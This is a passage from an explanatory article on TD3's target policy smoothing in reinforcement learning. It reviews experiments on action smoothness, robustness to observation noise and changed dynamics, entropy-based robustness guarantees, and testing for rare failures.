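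They trained five runs per method and measured how jerky the policies' actions were with a smoothness score based on the frequencies in the action signal. A lower score means smoother actions. Each cell below gives the result for standard TD3, followed by the result with PAVE:

| Task | Return | Smoothness score | Largest measured M | States with a strict peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 228 → 265 | 1.81 → 0.54 | 990 → 151 | 35% → 84% |
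| Pendulum | −169 → −168 | 1.59 → 0.35 | 447 → 210 | 47% → 100% |
| Reacher | −3.55 → −4.02 | 0.053 → 0.039 | 16 → 26 | 100% → 99% |
| Ant | 4,299 → 4,649 | 2.04 → 1.77 | 8,067 → 5,962 | 17% → 66% |
| Hopper | 3,056 → 3,305 | 2.72 → 0.95 | 8,831 → 934 | 26% → 86% |
| Walker2d | 4,834 → 5,563 | 1.99 → 1.27 | 1,923 → 643 | 14% → 64% |

The actions became smoother on all six tasks. On five of them, M fell and strict peaks became more common, as the theory predicts. On Reacher, M rose and the score still improved slightly, though by about as much as it varied between runs.

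The code builds on Stable-Baselines3, where target policy smoothing is on by default, so the standard TD3 agents probably used it. If so, smoothing did not give their critics well-shaped peaks. On LunarLander, the largest measured M grew from 273 after 100,000 steps to 1,105 after 500,000. M might have grown faster without smoothing, but the experiments included no version without it.

Lee and colleagues also trained all eight combinations of the three terms on Walker2d. In this table, each cell gives the result without the curvature term, followed by the result with it:

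| Other terms | Return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4,589 → 4,896 | 1.828 → 1.650 |
| Noise in the state | 5,059 → 5,177 | 1.754 → 1.718 |
| Consecutive states | 4,788 → 5,537 | 1.823 → 1.918 |
| Both | 5,010 → 5,502 | 2.095 → 1.483 |

Without the curvature term, the two terms that reduce M made the actions jerkier, raising the score from 1.828 to 2.095. Using all three terms lowered it to 1.483. Lee and colleagues take this as confirmation that reducing M isn't enough if the curvature also disappears.

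Their earlier experiment partly contradicts this. Adding the same two terms without the curvature term clearly improved the Walker2d score, lowering it from 1.990 to 1.497, and adding the curvature term lowered it further to 1.272. The two experiments ran on different hardware, and the paper gives no spread between runs for the eight combinations. Using all three terms gave the best score in both experiments, but it remains uncertain whether the other two are harmful without the curvature term.

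Blondé and colleagues proposed that smoothing acts as a penalty on the critic's slope. Lee and colleagues added such a penalty, λ‖∇ₐQ‖², to TD3's critic loss. On LunarLander, it made the actions jerkier at every weight with a reported result, with jerkiness scores ranging from 2.12 at λ = 0.01 to 3.30 at λ = 1. On Walker2d, the smallest weight lowered the score from 1.99 to 1.66, but λ = 1 raised it to 2.28. Flattening the critic's slopes therefore doesn't reliably steady the policy. However, TD3's noise doesn't actually impose this penalty, so the result is weak evidence about the noise itself.

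A policy can also produce smooth actions and still perform badly. On Humanoid, standard TD3 had an excellent smoothness score of 0.06 (lower is smoother) because it had barely learned anything and produced nearly constant actions. Its return was 309, compared with 2,894 for PAVE, whose smoothness score was 0.76.

### Tests with noisy observations

Lee and colleagues then added uniform random noise to the observations of trained policies, scaled separately for each component. At the lowest and highest noise levels, the results were:

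| Task and method | Return at 0.01 | Return at 0.1 | Score at 0.01 | Score at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, standard TD3 | 4,837 | 4,688 | 2.01 | 2.39 |
| Walker2d, PAVE | 5,569 | 5,537 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| LunarLander, standard TD3 | 213 | 189 | 1.93 | 2.50 |
| LunarLander, PAVE | 255 | 219 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

PAVE had the higher return at every noise level, but it also started higher. As noise increased on Walker2d, standard TD3 lost about 3% of its return and PAVE lost less than 1%. On LunarLander, PAVE lost 35 points and standard TD3 lost 24. PAVE's score also rose more on both tasks, although its actions remained smoother throughout. So PAVE's advantage under noise came largely from better policies, and only the Walker2d returns suggest that it made them less sensitive to noise.

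Standard TD3 withstood these perturbations fairly well on Walker2d. It is unknown whether smoothing contributed, because the test did not include a version of TD3 without smoothing. The noise was random, and an adversary could choose much more harmful errors of the same size.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, acted on the policy's sensitivity more directly. In one version of DDPG, they added this penalty to the actor's loss:

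λ · max ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖², with the maximum over all perceived states s̃ within a distance of s

The algorithm uses ten steps of gradient ascent to search for the small observation error that changes the action most, then trains the actor to reduce that change. This lowers J in the states the agent has visited.

A second version instead penalises the critic, using the largest value of (Q(s, a) − Q(s̃, a))². This is a less direct way to steady the policy. If Q(s, a) = V(s) − 5(a − 2s)², the best action is 2s whatever V is, so a steep V increases the penalty without changing the best action. V doesn't affect PAVE's penalties, because they compare slopes of Q with respect to the action, and V doesn't depend on the action.

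Shen and colleagues trained ten policies per method for about 500,000 steps each on Swimmer and HalfCheetah. They then tested the policies with two kinds of observation error: uniform random noise, and an attack that searched for the error that would change the policy's action most. DDPG's return fell more slowly with either penalty than without one as the errors grew, though the paper shows this only as curves. Because the attack targets the change in action, not the loss of return, other errors of the same size could reduce the return more.

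Shen and colleagues kept all other settings the same, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of one change than any available test of TD3's smoothing. It shows that training against observation errors can help a deterministic policy. The result doesn't carry over to TD3's smoothing, which adds noise to the next action and leaves the recorded state unchanged.

### Changed masses, friction and forces

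A change in the robot's body or surroundings can resemble an action error. If a robot becomes 10% heavier, a force of 1 accelerates it only as much as a force of 0.91 did before, a difference well within the smoothing noise. But the extra weight reduces the effect of every action. As with the miscalibrated motor, a margin learned from independent noise may not cover the accumulated effect.

Other changes to the dynamics can't be reproduced by perturbing the action. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second brakes with locked wheels before an edge. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 it slides 0.41 metres, and with 0.4 it slides 0.51 metres. While the wheels stay locked, slight noise in the brake command doesn't change the stopping distance. Smoothing would therefore add no margin against a slippery floor, even though a one-fifth drop in friction could send the vehicle over the edge.

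Changing the dynamics was already a standard robustness test before TD3. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained policies with the normal simulator settings, then tested them with different torso masses and friction coefficients. Their returns fell significantly when the friction changed, while policies trained against an adversary held up better. This shows how sensitive an ordinary policy can be to changed dynamics, but not whether target policy smoothing helps, because smoothing came later.

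Tools now exist for a test that isolates the effect of target policy smoothing. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite adds ranges of physical settings and adversarial changes to the dynamics to the usual simulated robot tasks. Another suite, Robust-Gymnasium, can disturb observations, actions, rewards and dynamics. An experimenter could run the test across a grid of masses and friction coefficients.

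### Learning in noisy versions of the tasks

Debes and Tuytelaars tested their distributional method, which trains the critic's slope directly, in two noisy versions of six robot tasks. One version multiplied the whole observation by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, chosen once per episode, so the true value of a joint angle observed as 0.5 could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.63. The other version added normally distributed noise to the robot's positions and velocities.

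Besides the TD3 variant, Debes and Tuytelaars compared their method with MAGE, an earlier method that trains the slope without modelling randomness. All the methods learned from transitions generated by a learned model of the environment, with ten critic updates per real step. The new method outperformed every baseline on three of the six tasks with observation noise, most clearly on Ant and Humanoid, and on three tasks with noise in the dynamics. MAGE's performance dropped sharply on Walker2d and Humanoid with observation noise. The new method kept its advantage over the baselines when the range of observation factors was widened to 0.7–1.3.

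The results are curves and bar charts of learning in each environment, so they measure how well the methods learn when noise is present during training. They don't show how a policy trained without noise would cope with it later. As in the example of gusts at the edge, a critic trained on noisy transitions can learn their average effect without target smoothing.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of smoothing, because it is unclear which agents used it. Debes and Tuytelaars write that smoothing was the only TD3 modification they kept, but then justify leaving it out because similar work does. Their pseudocode for the new method computes the next action without noise but keeps two critics and delayed actor updates.

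A small regression experiment gives a reason to be wary of fixed noise. A network learned to predict y = k · sin(x), with k drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 4. Adding noise to x made the network's slope steadier but biased its predictions, and the bias grew with the noise. Averaging a sine wave over normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces its amplitude by 0.5%, but a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces it by 12%. The right amount of noise therefore depends on the function, which the user usually doesn't know. The experiment added noise to the input of the network being trained, as Smoothie does, so it illustrates the tradeoff but doesn't test TD3's version of it.

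### Why the guarantee for entropy doesn't carry over

Soft actor-critic has a theoretical claim to robustness that TD3 lacks. Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2021 that policies trained to maximise entropy along with return are robust to certain disturbances. A single decision with reward r(a) shows how entropy can provide such protection. For a random policy π and an entropy weight α,

E[r(a)] + αH(π) = min E[r(a) − c(a)], with the minimum over all c for which ∫ exp(c(a)/α) da ≤ 1

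Here H(π) is the entropy and c(a) is the amount by which an adversary cuts the reward for action a. The condition allows large cuts only over a narrow range of actions. With α = 0.2, for instance, the adversary can cut at most about 0.92 across a range of width 0.01. The left side is what the agent maximises, and the right side is its expected reward under the worst permitted cut. An agent that spreads its actions loses less, because the adversary can't make large cuts everywhere.

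This protection applies only to a policy that keeps acting randomly. TD3's finished policy is deterministic, so an adversary could cut the reward for the policy's chosen action without limit. The noise in TD3's target doesn't change this, because the agent never executes the noisy actions. SAC also loses the protection if it uses its mean action at test time, as it normally does.

Adding an entropy term to TD3 would not help much either. The entropy of normal noise depends only on σ, which is fixed, so the term would add the same constant whichever action the actor chose. A policy that always executed TD3's noise would still satisfy the formula, but its actor would need training on noisy current actions to make the best use of it.

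### Rare failures and sudden drops in return

A policy with a good average return can still fail occasionally. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and has a 0.01% chance of falling at each step. It falls in about 9.5% of 1,000-step episodes, but with γ = 0.99 the risk lowers the policy's discounted value only from 100 to about 99. Errors in the critic could easily hide a difference that small, so the actor might not learn to avoid falling.

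Smoothing can make such a danger visible. Suppose the robot always walks 0.4 from an edge on one side, and real disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 affect its movements. It falls about once in 31,500 steps, or in 3% of 1,000-step episodes. Smoothing noise with σ = 0.2 crosses the edge in 2.3% of targets, about 700 times as often as the real disturbances do. If the critic's estimates reflect that those movements lead to a fall, the learned value drops to about 31. The policy would then learn to keep away from the edge, but it could become excessively cautious. It would favor a perfectly safe gait that earns only 0.32 per step over one that earns 1 per step and falls in 3% of episodes.

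Sudden failures can also come from changes to the policy itself. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studied the return landscape, which is the return as a function of the policy's parameters, for continuous control. Where the landscape drops sharply, one small update can turn a working policy into one that makes the agent fall.

Long episodes and failure states help create such cliffs. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) measures how a simulated humanoid's performance over 1,000 steps varies with a single network parameter in its trained policy. Each action affects the states in which the policy acts later, so a small initial difference can grow. Ending the episode when the humanoid falls adds jumps in performance, because a slight change in the policy can decide whether the remaining rewards are lost.

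A safety margin learned from smoothing could reduce these sudden drops in return. In the edge example, the policy trained without smoothing walks at d = 0 and earns 15. If an update shifts its second action by 0.05 towards the edge, it falls every time and earns −85. The policy trained with smoothing walks at d = 0.5 and still earns 10 after the same update. But an update can shift actions in the same direction in many states at once, and the effects can add up over an episode, which seldom happens with independent smoothing noise.

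The TD3 ablation doesn't show how much smoothing contributed to full TD3's smaller drop in return late in training on Hopper. A direct test would save policies from successive updates in training runs with and without smoothing, and compare how often each policy fails.

Testing for rare failures takes many more episodes than usual. Fujimoto and colleagues averaged ten episodes per measurement, but a policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a 90% chance of completing ten without failing. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 300 episodes for that policy, and about 3,000 for one that fails in 0.1% of episodes.
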